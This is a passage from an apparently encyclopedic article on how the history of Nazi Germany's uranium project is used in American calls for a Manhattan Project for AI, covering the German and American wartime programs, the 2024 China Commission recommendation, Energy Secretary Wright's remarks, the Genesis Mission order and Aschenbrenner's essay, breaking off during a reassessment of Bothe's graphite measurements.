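# The German-bomb precedent in calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

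## What the Allies feared and what Germany had

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs by 1945. The scientists who first pressed for it, several of them refugees from Hitler, feared that Nazi Germany would get an atomic bomb first. Late in the war, Allied investigators found that Germany was not close to having one. The fear, the race it prompted and the later finding can be called the German-bomb precedent. Since 2024, Americans who want a "Manhattan Project" for artificial intelligence (AI) to stay ahead of China have used this precedent in their arguments, and so have those who think such a project would be a mistake.

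### Fission and the two roads to a bomb

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in the cores of atoms. They found that the uranium nucleus had broken into two roughly equal pieces. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, calculated with her nephew Otto Frisch how much energy the break released, and Frisch named the process fission.

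Physicists thought of weapons at once because splitting uranium can start a chain reaction, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history. A uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons. This reaction can be controlled to produce steady heat and power, but if uncontrolled it can cause an enormous explosion.

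Natural uranium makes poor bomb material because only one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the variety that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, which is very hard because the two varieties are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than one percent.

A reactor, then called a "pile", is an assembly of uranium and a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) that slows neutrons and so makes further fissions more likely. A pile is much too big to be a bomb, but some of the uranium-238 inside it turns into plutonium, a new element that splits even more readily than uranium-235 and that chemists can extract. A government that wanted a bomb therefore had to enrich uranium or breed plutonium. Both required factories, so a laboratory with a small experimental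 pile was still very far from a bomb.

### The American start

Three Hungarian refugee physicists, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to alert President Franklin Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein wrote that uranium might soon become an important source of energy. He thought it conceivable, though less certain, that the same process would yield "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". He added that one such bomb, taken into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port and some of the surrounding land (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

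Einstein's letter to Roosevelt ended with his evidence about Germany, which was circumstantial. He understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He also pointed out that the son of von Weizsäcker, a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American uranium experiments. The son, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, later worked on the German uranium project.

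Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House on 11 October 1939. By Gosling's account the President was noncommittal that day but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning that the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee, which made its first outlay, $6,000, in February 1940. Through 1940 universities did most of the research, and private foundations paid for most of it. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel still could not say when a bomb would be ready, except that it would not be before 1945. This was little help to Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who had to decide whether uranium research deserved wartime money.

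Bush changed his mind in July 1941, when he saw a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who had built on a memorandum by Frisch and his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941.

Roosevelt approved only an investigation at that meeting, although the American decision is often dated to it. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he told Bush to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, and to come back to him before starting production. In November the Academy's panel estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Eleven days later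 the scientists in charge of uranium research met to discuss a new policy of all-out effort. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that only the military value of a bomb could justify such an effort. Roosevelt sent back his handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942.

The army joined the project in the summer of 1942. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December, and Roosevelt authorized the full-scale plants on 28 December, according to the official summary *The Manhattan Project: Its Story*. Gosling concludes in *The Manhattan Project* that no single decision created the bomb project. The commitment grew in steps over about fifteen months, and the fear of being behind Germany was present at every step.

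### The German uranium project

Germany had organized sooner. In April 1939 Abraham Esau, a physicist at the Reich Research Council, gathered the first "Uranium Club". When war broke out in September, the Army Ordnance Office took over the work and requisitioned the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. It also drafted several leading scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and a founder of quantum mechanics. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Gottstein (2016) writes that they were assigned to find out whether a nuclear bomb was feasible. Gottstein, who worked for two decades in the institute that Heisenberg directed after the war, writes in Heisenberg's defense.

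Mark Walker, a historian at Union College in New York who has spent his career on the subject, describes what followed as the work of a few dozen scientists. They tested methods of separating the two kinds of uranium and experimented with model reactors. In May 1940, Army Ordnance chose heavy water as the moderator after an unfavorable measurement of German graphite, and drew its supply from a plant in occupied Norway. Progress was modest, and nobody in power pressed for more. Until the autumn of 1941, Germany was winning its campaigns quickly and did not seem to need a new kind of weapon.

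Then the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled. In December 1941 the German leadership ordered an end to research that would not bring results in time for the war, and Army Ordnance had to decide what to do with its uranium project. By then, according to Gottstein, Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb could in principle be made from enriched uranium or plutonium, but that it would take many years and exceed Germany's means in wartime, and probably those of its enemies. The army judged that the research could not influence the outcome of the war, and during 1942 it handed the project over to the civilian Research Council.

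The best evidence of how far the work had come is a report that Army Ordnance drew up for a review conference in February 1942. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares the report's opening and closing pages, which praise plutonium as a possible explosive, with the technical chapters in between. Those chapters run to more than a hundred pages and draw on 140 secret papers, but they show no sign that anyone had pursued the idea, although German physicists had known of it since the summer of 1940. They also contain nothing on how a bomb would work, beyond an early sketch by Heisenberg of a reactor running out of control. The plan for future work put a working reactor first, followed by possible uses such as driving ships. The army's authors thought that they could not yet reliably assess the prospects for explosives.

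German leaders knew that a bomb was conceivable. Walker describes a talk in which Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would make explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect". He did not promise a weapon in time for this war, but he persuaded them that Germany had to keep up its research because the Americans were probably working on the problem. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, backed the project as reactor research. By June 1942 Speer was convinced that a bomb was out of the question for this war, and Popp and colleagues write that he started the V-2 rocket program only then. The program cost some two billion marks, so the regime could pay for a very large weapons program when it wanted one.

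In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, Reed (2025) notes that the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 were decisive in both Germany and the United States. German officials lowered the priority of the work because they thought a bomb would come too late, while American officials raised it because a bomb might decide the war if the fighting lasted long enough.

Germany was left with a series of small reactor experiments. In the spring of 1942 Heisenberg and Robert Döpel, in Leipzig, built a pile that gave out more neutrons than they fed into it, and Fermi's group reached the same point a few weeks later. On this basis Walker calls the German and American projects comparable up to that summer. Reed objects that British and American physicists had by then worked through critical mass (the least material that will sustain a chain reaction), triggering and yield,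 while the Germans had nothing similar. The two positions can be reconciled, since the Germans had kept pace in reactor physics, on a far smaller scale, but had barely begun on the physics of a bomb.

An accident destroyed the Leipzig pile in June 1942. Allied bombing later drove most of Heisenberg's Berlin institute to small towns in southwestern Germany. His team ran its last experiment in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, using about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water, but did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction.

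### The two programs in people and money

Most of the figures below come from Popp and colleagues. The German headcount is a common estimate for 1942, when the project was at its largest.

| | Manhattan Project | German uranium project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about $2 billion | about 10 million marks (some $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate) |
| People at the peak | about 125,000 (mid-1944) | about 70 scientists (1942) |
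| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in one pilot reactor at Oak Ridge | about 13,700 kg produced in the whole war |
| Self-sustaining chain reaction | December 1942 | never |
| Factories for bomb material | Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium); Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | none |

The two headcounts are not fully comparable, because the American figure includes construction crews and the German one counts only scientists. The seventy Germans, of whom perhaps forty spent most of their time on fission, are better compared with the staff of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. It employed about 2,500 scientists, engineers and technicians at its peak. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, or one American in 250.

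At the exchange rate, the Manhattan Project cost 500 times as much as the German project. Popp and colleagues reckon, however, that a given number of marks burdened the German economy about as much as the same number of dollars burdened the American one, which makes the ratio 200 to one. Germany spent far less by either measure. The electricity for a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly $8 million, at least as much as Germany spent on its whole project.

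Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, because Oak Ridge cost $1.2 billion and a German copy would have been an easy target for bombers. Plutonium was cheaper, with Hanford costing about $390 million. They think Germany might conceivably have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an aggressive program by about the middle of 1940, but they consider even that very unlikely. In mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France, and nobody in its government was asking for such a program.

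### Alsos and Farm Hall

The Americans had little reliable intelligence on any of this until late in the war, as Gosling acknowledges in a note to *The Manhattan Project*. In late 1943 they formed the Alsos Mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the armies through Italy, France and Germany to find out what the enemy's nuclear physicists had done. By the end of 1944, with the help of papers from Strasbourg, its members had concluded that there was no threat of a German bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. In April 1945 they reached the cellar at Haigerloch. According to Gottstein, the Allies at first mistook the small pile there for an inadequate attempt at a bomb.

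Alsos teams collected about 400 secret reports, detained scientists and searched laboratories. They found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development. The mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no meaningful nuclear weapons program.

From July 1945 the Allies held ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones hidden in the walls. The detainees assumed that their knowledge was valuable. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) follows their conversations through the evening of 6 August, when they learned about Hiroshima. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When told it had not, he attributed the story to some American dilettante. He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, and Hahn reminded him that he had once said a bomb would need very little.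 After the nine o'clock news, they could no longer doubt that the bomb was atomic.

The talk turned to why Germany had not built a bomb. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government put 120,000 men to work on one. Weizsäcker's explanation was more flattering. He said the physicists had, on principle, not wanted to succeed. Hahn told him he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, told a colleague that the claim was absurd, or at most true of Weizsäcker himself.

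The British kept the transcripts secret until 1992. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, took two lectures that Heisenberg gave at Farm Hall as proof that Heisenberg had never worked on a bomb. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe as saying that Heisenberg lacked critical information he could have derived had he tried. Walker is more cautious and attributes much of the prisoners' confusion to scant news and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. The recordings are much better evidence of what these men knew than of what they had wanted, because they were prisoners of the winning side and had every reason to start making their past look better.

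### What did not exist

Germany had a state uranium project, which its army ran for more than two years and whose scientists told the government that a weapon was possible in principle. They built experimental piles, and a group in Hamburg had centrifuges made for enriching uranium, though these never got past the experimental stage. But Germany had no industrial program to make a bomb. It had no bomb design and no plant for producing enriched uranium or plutonium, and it had not decided to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues write that a German bomb program did not fail, because nobody ever started one. The Department of Energy nonetheless still captions a photograph of Heisenberg as the leader of the German atomic bomb program.

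The remaining disagreements are mostly about motive and competence. Walker holds that whether the scientists "tried" depends on what the word means, because the Nazi state never made the industrial effort but the scientists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues dispute that the scientists did all they could. They point out that no one in the project ever worked out a theory of the bomb, and that Heisenberg helped block a plan to bring to Germany the Copenhagen cyclotron, a particle accelerator suited to making the first traces of plutonium. The journalist Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) and credited Heisenberg with keeping the weapon from Hitler. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued nearly the reverse in 1998, that Heisenberg had misunderstood the physics and was quite willing to serve the regime. Gottstein, though sympathetic to Heisenberg,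 rejects sabotage and moral scruple as explanations. In his view, Heisenberg was relieved that the cost and time required had settled the matter for him.

Gottstein and Walker also disagree about Heisenberg's visit to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Gottstein sees it as a clumsy attempt to ask whether physicists everywhere might hold back from building nuclear weapons. Walker thinks Heisenberg hoped to learn how far the Americans had got, because he feared their bombs would fall on Germany.

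Only the German historian Rainer Karlsch disputes the technical account. In *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), he used newly available documents in Moscow to argue that a German group had built nuclear devices. Popp and colleagues reply that the devices he describes, which would have relied on fusion, were physically impossible. Even if Karlsch were right, Germany would still have had no equivalent of the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

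### Why the history has come back

The current debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. Supporters of an American crash program, a government-led effort that puts speed above cost, believe China could build these systems first. They cite the Second World War, when the United States built the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany despite Germany's head start. Critics say the United States was racing a rival that had already dropped out, and they suspect it is about to misjudge China in the same way.

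## Officials who call for a second Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally asked Congress for an AI crash program. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government AGI project in a widely read essay. The Commission has only advisory power. Congress created it in October 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, recalls in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was then opening normal trade relations with China and wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch.

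### The Commission's recommendation

The Commission made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* and named ten as the most important. In the first of those ten, it asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI.

The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to pay for them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a supplier must fill government orders rated DO before its ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX before all others. The Pentagon keeps DX for a few programs of the highest national priority. With this rating, an AGI project could oblige a chipmaker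 to serve it ahead of other customers. The Commission did not say which items the "ecosystem" included or how much money Congress should provide. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report of the same day, Tong noted the lack of any specific investment strategy.

The Commission also defined the goal loosely. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence, so Congress could not have told from the definition when the race would be over.

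The Commission had held six public hearings during the year and heard 59 expert witnesses. One hearing dealt with current and emerging technologies, and the others covered subjects such as consumer products, the Middle East and Chinese stockpiling. Members also received briefings, some classified, and travelled to Taiwan and Japan. All 12 voted to approve the report and send it to Congress. They voted on the report as a whole, so no member objected to the AGI proposal strongly enough to vote against the report, but some may have supported the proposal only weakly.

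The recommendation, the Commission's letter to Congress and the report's introduction do not mention Germany or a wartime race. The members used "Manhattan Project" only to describe the kind of program they wanted. The recommendation does not name China either, although the word "racing" implies an opponent. The introduction mentions AI once, in a list of industries that China hopes to dominate, along with aviation, batteries and robotics. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes a passage of the report that calls the United States and China "neck and neck", but the Commission was judging emerging technologies in general and said the lead varied among them. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare".

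### How the commissioners defended it

Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission, made the case by stressing how fast China was advancing toward AGI and warning that global power could shift as a result.

Kuiken, who first proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, explained his reasoning to Axios early in 2025. He had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover it. He argued that the United States therefore had to act decisively and be "the first mover". Vannevar Bush and his colleagues were in a similar position in 1941, when they knew very little about German work and prepared for the worst. Kuiken's argument does not depend on anyone having found a Chinese AGI program, so gaps in the intelligence do not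 weaken it. But this also means that no lack of evidence could count against it, and it would support a crash program whether or not China was racing.

Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, joined Kuiken for the interview. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivaled American ones, and Schriver found the timing helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. He was not troubled by the government's retreat from regulating AI. He said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

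Kuiken said the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had both worked through contracts with industry, and he expected an AGI project to do the same. The comparison is partly fair, since companies such as DuPont, which built the Hanford plutonium works, did much of the wartime construction. But the army directed that work and the government owned the plants, whereas today's AI companies own their models and data centers. Kuiken said the Commission had more or less left the arrangements for an AGI project to the executive branch.

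Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged that there would be risks to confront, but said he would rather the American government have the technology than the Chinese one. His answer doesn't address loss of control. Which government owns an AGI matters a great deal if the system obeys its owner, but if it no longer obeys anyone, the winner of the race would be the first to face that problem.

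### What became of the recommendation

A year later, the Commission did not repeat the proposal among its public priorities. The *2025 Report to Congress*, again approved by all 12 members, marks ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important. Nine of those are public, and none calls for an AGI program. The other, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it repeats the proposal.

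The closest successor in the Commission's public list of recommendations concerns quantum computers, which can solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines. The Commission wanted a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with significant funding, new laboratories and an institute for quantum software. Einstein had offered Roosevelt a few circumstantial signs of German interest in uranium. The Commission instead openly presumed, for the purposes of this recommendation, that China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break today's codes, and was probably hiding where its best work was and how far it had got. It justified this presumption on the ground that coming second might do irreversible damage.

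On AI, the members proposed restrictions rather than a race. They said customers in China and other "countries of concern" should rent access to the most powerful chips through the cloud, where American suppliers could watch for military use, instead of buying them.

The Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. Schriver now chairs the Commission and Kuiken is vice chair, so the two men who defended the AGI project to Axios lead the body that proposed it. One chapter covers China's bid to control the "AI stack", the technologies from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, describes the main recommendations, out of 30 in total. The Commission wants independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) before Americans use them in critical infrastructure,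 in national security work or with sensitive personal data. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that their sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary does not mention a crash program for AGI.

*Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the Commission's staff, still cites the 2024 definition of AGI but mainly describes a different kind of competition, centered on factories. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt them widely and collect industrial data as they use them. The paper concludes that this could give China an advantage even if American export controls limit the chips it has for training new models. An American program to reach AGI first would not obviously counter that advantage.

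### Chris Wright and the Nazi race

Chris Wright, a former oil and gas executive who became energy secretary in February 2025, has used the German case more directly than any other official. His department traces its origins to the Manhattan Project and oversees 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. He began touring them three weeks after taking office.

On Monday 24 February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke to reporters outside the Los Alamos house where J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime laboratory's director, had lived. Laskey reports in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* that Wright praised the scientists for producing a weapon ahead of America's enemies in two and a half years. He called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and said it would be "equally harrowing if we end up second".

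In a newspaper article the next day, Wright wrote that advances in nuclear physics had raised "concerns that Nazi Germany might be the first" to make a bomb, "a threat too great to fathom". His department reprinted the article in *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), with a statement in which he called on the country's scientists to win "the next race: AI".

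At Oak Ridge on 28 February, Wright said that Nazi Germany and the United States "began a race" for the first atomic weapon just as the war was starting (Biefeldt, 2025, *Greg Brockman, OpenAI, DOE Secretary Chris Wright visit ORNL*). He asked his listeners to imagine today's world if the Nazis had built it first. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project two", he told them, and he said it was just as critical that the country win this time.

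The article is accurate, because Americans did have those concerns, but at Oak Ridge Wright described an actual race between the United States and Germany. Both governments took up uranium research in the autumn of 1939, but neither was building a weapon then. The German army was giving up its project while the United States was committing itself to building a bomb.

A Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe, but Wright's thought experiment supports racing only if there was some chance that Germany would have built one had the Americans held back. Popp and colleagues think there was almost no chance. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the first American bomb was ready, so the American weapon played no part in preventing a German one.

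Wright did not always mention Germany. In the official statement from the same visit, the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he called the Manhattan Project one of the greatest scientific and engineering accomplishments in history and announced "a new Manhattan Project", but did not mention the Nazis. He was there to launch a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", at which researchers from nine laboratories spent a day trying out AI models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies taking part. Wright's main practical demand was for more electricity. He told reporters that the country had to win the energy race before it could win "the AI arms race".

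### The Genesis Mission

Nine months later, on 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which gave Wright's department an AI program. In the opening section, Trump says the United States is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He credits that project with helping to win the Second World War and laying the foundation for the Department of Energy and its laboratories. He does not identify a rival in either race, and the order names neither Germany nor China.

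The program has little in common with the one the Commission had asked for. The order does not mention AGI. It directs the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform", which is to combine the department's supercomputers with the federal government's large collections of scientific data. Scientists would use the platform to train models for particular fields of research and to build AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks on their own. The agents would test hypotheses and run parts of experiments, in some cases in robotic laboratories. The order lists six priority areas: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the department hoped to double the productivity and impact of American research.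 Most of this plan for using AI in science would make sense even for a country with no rival.

The order also provides no money, which only Congress can appropriate. It uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, and the only expense it assigns outright is the cost of its own publication, which the Department of Energy pays. The Genesis Mission began as an instruction to organize resources that the department mostly already had, with help from companies and universities. The order even directs officials to look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad.

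Trump did set a fast timetable. Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the computers and 120 days to choose the first data and models. A review of robotic laboratories was due after 240 days. After 270 days, on 21 August 2026, he was to try to demonstrate that the platform worked on at least one of the challenges. His first annual report to the President, on the platform's condition and results, was due by 24 November 2026. On this schedule, the Mission should have moved from planning to operation by late 2026.

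On the day of the signing, the White House cited a different precedent in its announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), which describes the Mission as inspired by the Apollo program. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* repeated the comparison in its headline. Kuiken had also mentioned Apollo and the Manhattan Project together. Officials can exchange one for the other because both were large, fast and successful, but fear of a Nazi bomb motivated only the Manhattan Project.

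### A warning, a model and a symbol

American officials have used the Manhattan Project as a warning of what might have happened if the United States had come second. They have also used it as a model of how a government can reach a difficult technical goal quickly by concentrating money, talent and industry, and as a symbol of national purpose, to remind Americans that they have done something like this before. Speakers mix these uses, but each of the main statements relies mainly on one.

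| Statement | What it takes from the Manhattan Project | Main use | Does it need a real German threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | A government program that races to a technology | Model | No |
| Kuiken's interview, early 2025 | Contracts with industry | Model | No |
| Wright's newspaper article, 25 February 2025 | The fear that Germany might be first | Warning | It needs the fear to have been reasonable |
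| Wright's remarks to reporters at Oak Ridge, 28 February 2025 | A race against Nazi Germany | Warning | Yes |
| Wright's official statement, same day | A great feat of science and engineering | Symbol | No |
| The Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Urgency, ambition and victory in war | Symbol | No |

The warning is the only use that depends on Germany, and it comes in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, which Wright used at Oak Ridge, the United States won a race that it might have lost to the Nazis. The Alsos Mission refuted this version in 1944 and 1945, when it found that Germany was far behind. In the weak form, nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb in 1941, and a mistake would have been unbearable. The Alsos findings do not refute the weak form, because it concerns what people could have known at the time. Kuiken's advice to expect surprises from China is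 a weak-form argument, although he did not cite Germany.

The Manhattan Project would be just as useful a model if Germany had never studied uranium, because Oak Ridge and Hanford would still show how a government can produce material for bombs in three years. But the model covers only how to run a crash program, not why to start one. In 1941 the reasons were the war and fear of Germany. The Commission borrowed the method without discussing those reasons, so its case for urgency has to rest entirely on what it can show about China and the value of reaching AGI first.

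The Manhattan Project's use as a symbol depends even less on Germany. Trump and Wright celebrate a victory that came after Germany had surrendered, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Historians still debate how much those bombs did to end the war, but the answer doesn't depend on what Heisenberg did. The fact that Germany had no bomb program is a good objection to what Wright said at Oak Ridge, but it has almost no bearing on the Genesis Mission order.

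## Essays that urge a national AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued for a second Manhattan Project at far greater length than any official. He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, and uses the history of the atomic bomb in several chapters.

### A forecast and three lessons

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from a forecast that by about 2027 AI systems would be able to do the work of AI researchers. Companies would run huge numbers of copies, research would speed up enormously, and superintelligence would follow by about 2030. A country that had it could do decades of military research in a few years. To show what such a lead is worth, he points to the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with weapons twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

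In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the US government will not leave superintelligence to a start-up, which he compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He predicts that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He does not think the government has to nationalize the companies, which might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

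Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls the project the only sane option and says an earlier start would be better, so the essay is also advocacy.

His best reason for wanting a large lead is safety. He argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear of China. With two years, it could stop for six months to make sure its systems were under control. Once rivals saw that they could not win, it could offer them the peaceful benefits of the technology in return for not building their own. This is a more serious answer to the problem of loss of control than the one Kuiken gave Axios, but it assumes that the leader would use its lead to be cautious. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging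 example, because work continued at full speed after the Alsos Mission had found, by the end of 1944, that there was no German bomb to beat.

Aschenbrenner takes three lessons from the 1940s. One is that the few people who see such a technology coming are ignored at first. Szilard grasped early that a bomb was possible, while many of his colleagues thought the prospect remote or felt it was proper to play it down. Opinion shifted as experimental results came in, and the government acted once most of the scientists were convinced. Aschenbrenner expects the same with AGI. He also compares the shift he expects to the weeks in early 2020 when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country.

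He also argues that governments are slow to act. After Einstein's letter, Fermi waited months for the committee's $6,000 (about $135,000 in today's money), and Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 the American uranium committee ignored British findings about the bomb for months. These two lessons concern how the US government reacts to a new technology and would hold even if Germany had never studied uranium. But both come from a case in which alarm about the technology was justified, so they can't show whether the current alarm about AI is justified.

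His third lesson is that American scientists adopted secrecy "just in time" to keep Germany on the wrong path. This lesson depends entirely on what happened in Germany.

### What he says about China

Aschenbrenner is more careful about China than Wright was about Germany. In *Situational Awareness* he calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", where "AGI-pilled" means convinced that AGI is close and will be decisive. He discusses what will happen "if and when" the party wakes up to AGI. He still wants Americans to "operate under the assumption" that they will face an all-out Chinese effort.

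Aschenbrenner's evidence concerns what China could do. *Situational Awareness* cites Chinese factories that could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a processor widely used to train AI. China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He expected American companies' methods to stay well ahead, but thought China could easily steal them.

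The standard objection from the German-bomb precedent is that the United States may be racing a rival that isn't trying to compete. Aschenbrenner more or less concedes that China wasn't in 2024. His case depends on a prediction that it will start, and critics reply that essays like his help make that happen.

### The graphite story

A reactor's moderator slows neutrons by making them bounce off light atoms, before uranium-238 can absorb too many of them. The moderator must also absorb very few neutrons itself. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many to work with natural uranium. The main candidates were therefore heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already produced by the ton.

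Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, measured for carbon in millibarns. A lower figure is better for a reactor. Heisenberg had estimated 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor was conceivable at up to 7.8 millibarns.

At Columbia University in 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite's neutron absorption at 3.0, which suggested that graphite would work. Szilard pressed Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper and thought the idea absurd, but eventually agreed not to publish. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from Siemens, the purest that German industry made in large quantities. They measured 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. Bothe concluded that even pure carbon would hardly work unless the uranium was enriched first.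 The German project continued with heavy water.

Aschenbrenner, relying on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that the Germans had nothing to check Bothe's figure against because Fermi had kept quiet. The error, he says, sent them down "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

He thinks American AI companies are now where the physicists were in 1940, with two kinds of secret to protect. The first is a finished model's weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training it. He compares their theft to the Nazis getting a duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The second is the methods used to train the best models, which one expert could explain to another in an hour's call. He thought these might soon be worth as much to China as having ten or more times its computing power. In 2024 he warned that the key breakthroughs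 would leak within 12 to 24 months unless the companies tightened security drastically. He believed full protection would require the government.

### What the German reports show

The events happened much as Aschenbrenner describes them, but historians of the German project now doubt that one caused the next. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the wartime reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data.

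They found that Bothe was wrong about carbon. He had measured 9.2 millibarns for the Siemens graphite as a whole. To find out how much of this came from impurities, he burned a sample and tested the ash, assuming the impurities would stay behind. The ash accounted for only 1.7, so he attributed the other 7.5 to the carbon. But the graphite contained boron, whose atoms absorb neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon atoms do, and much of it had escaped as gas. Bothe had no particular reason to suspect this. A colleague in Berlin had looked for boron in such graphite and found none, and chemists did not fully understand how it escapes until the 1950s.

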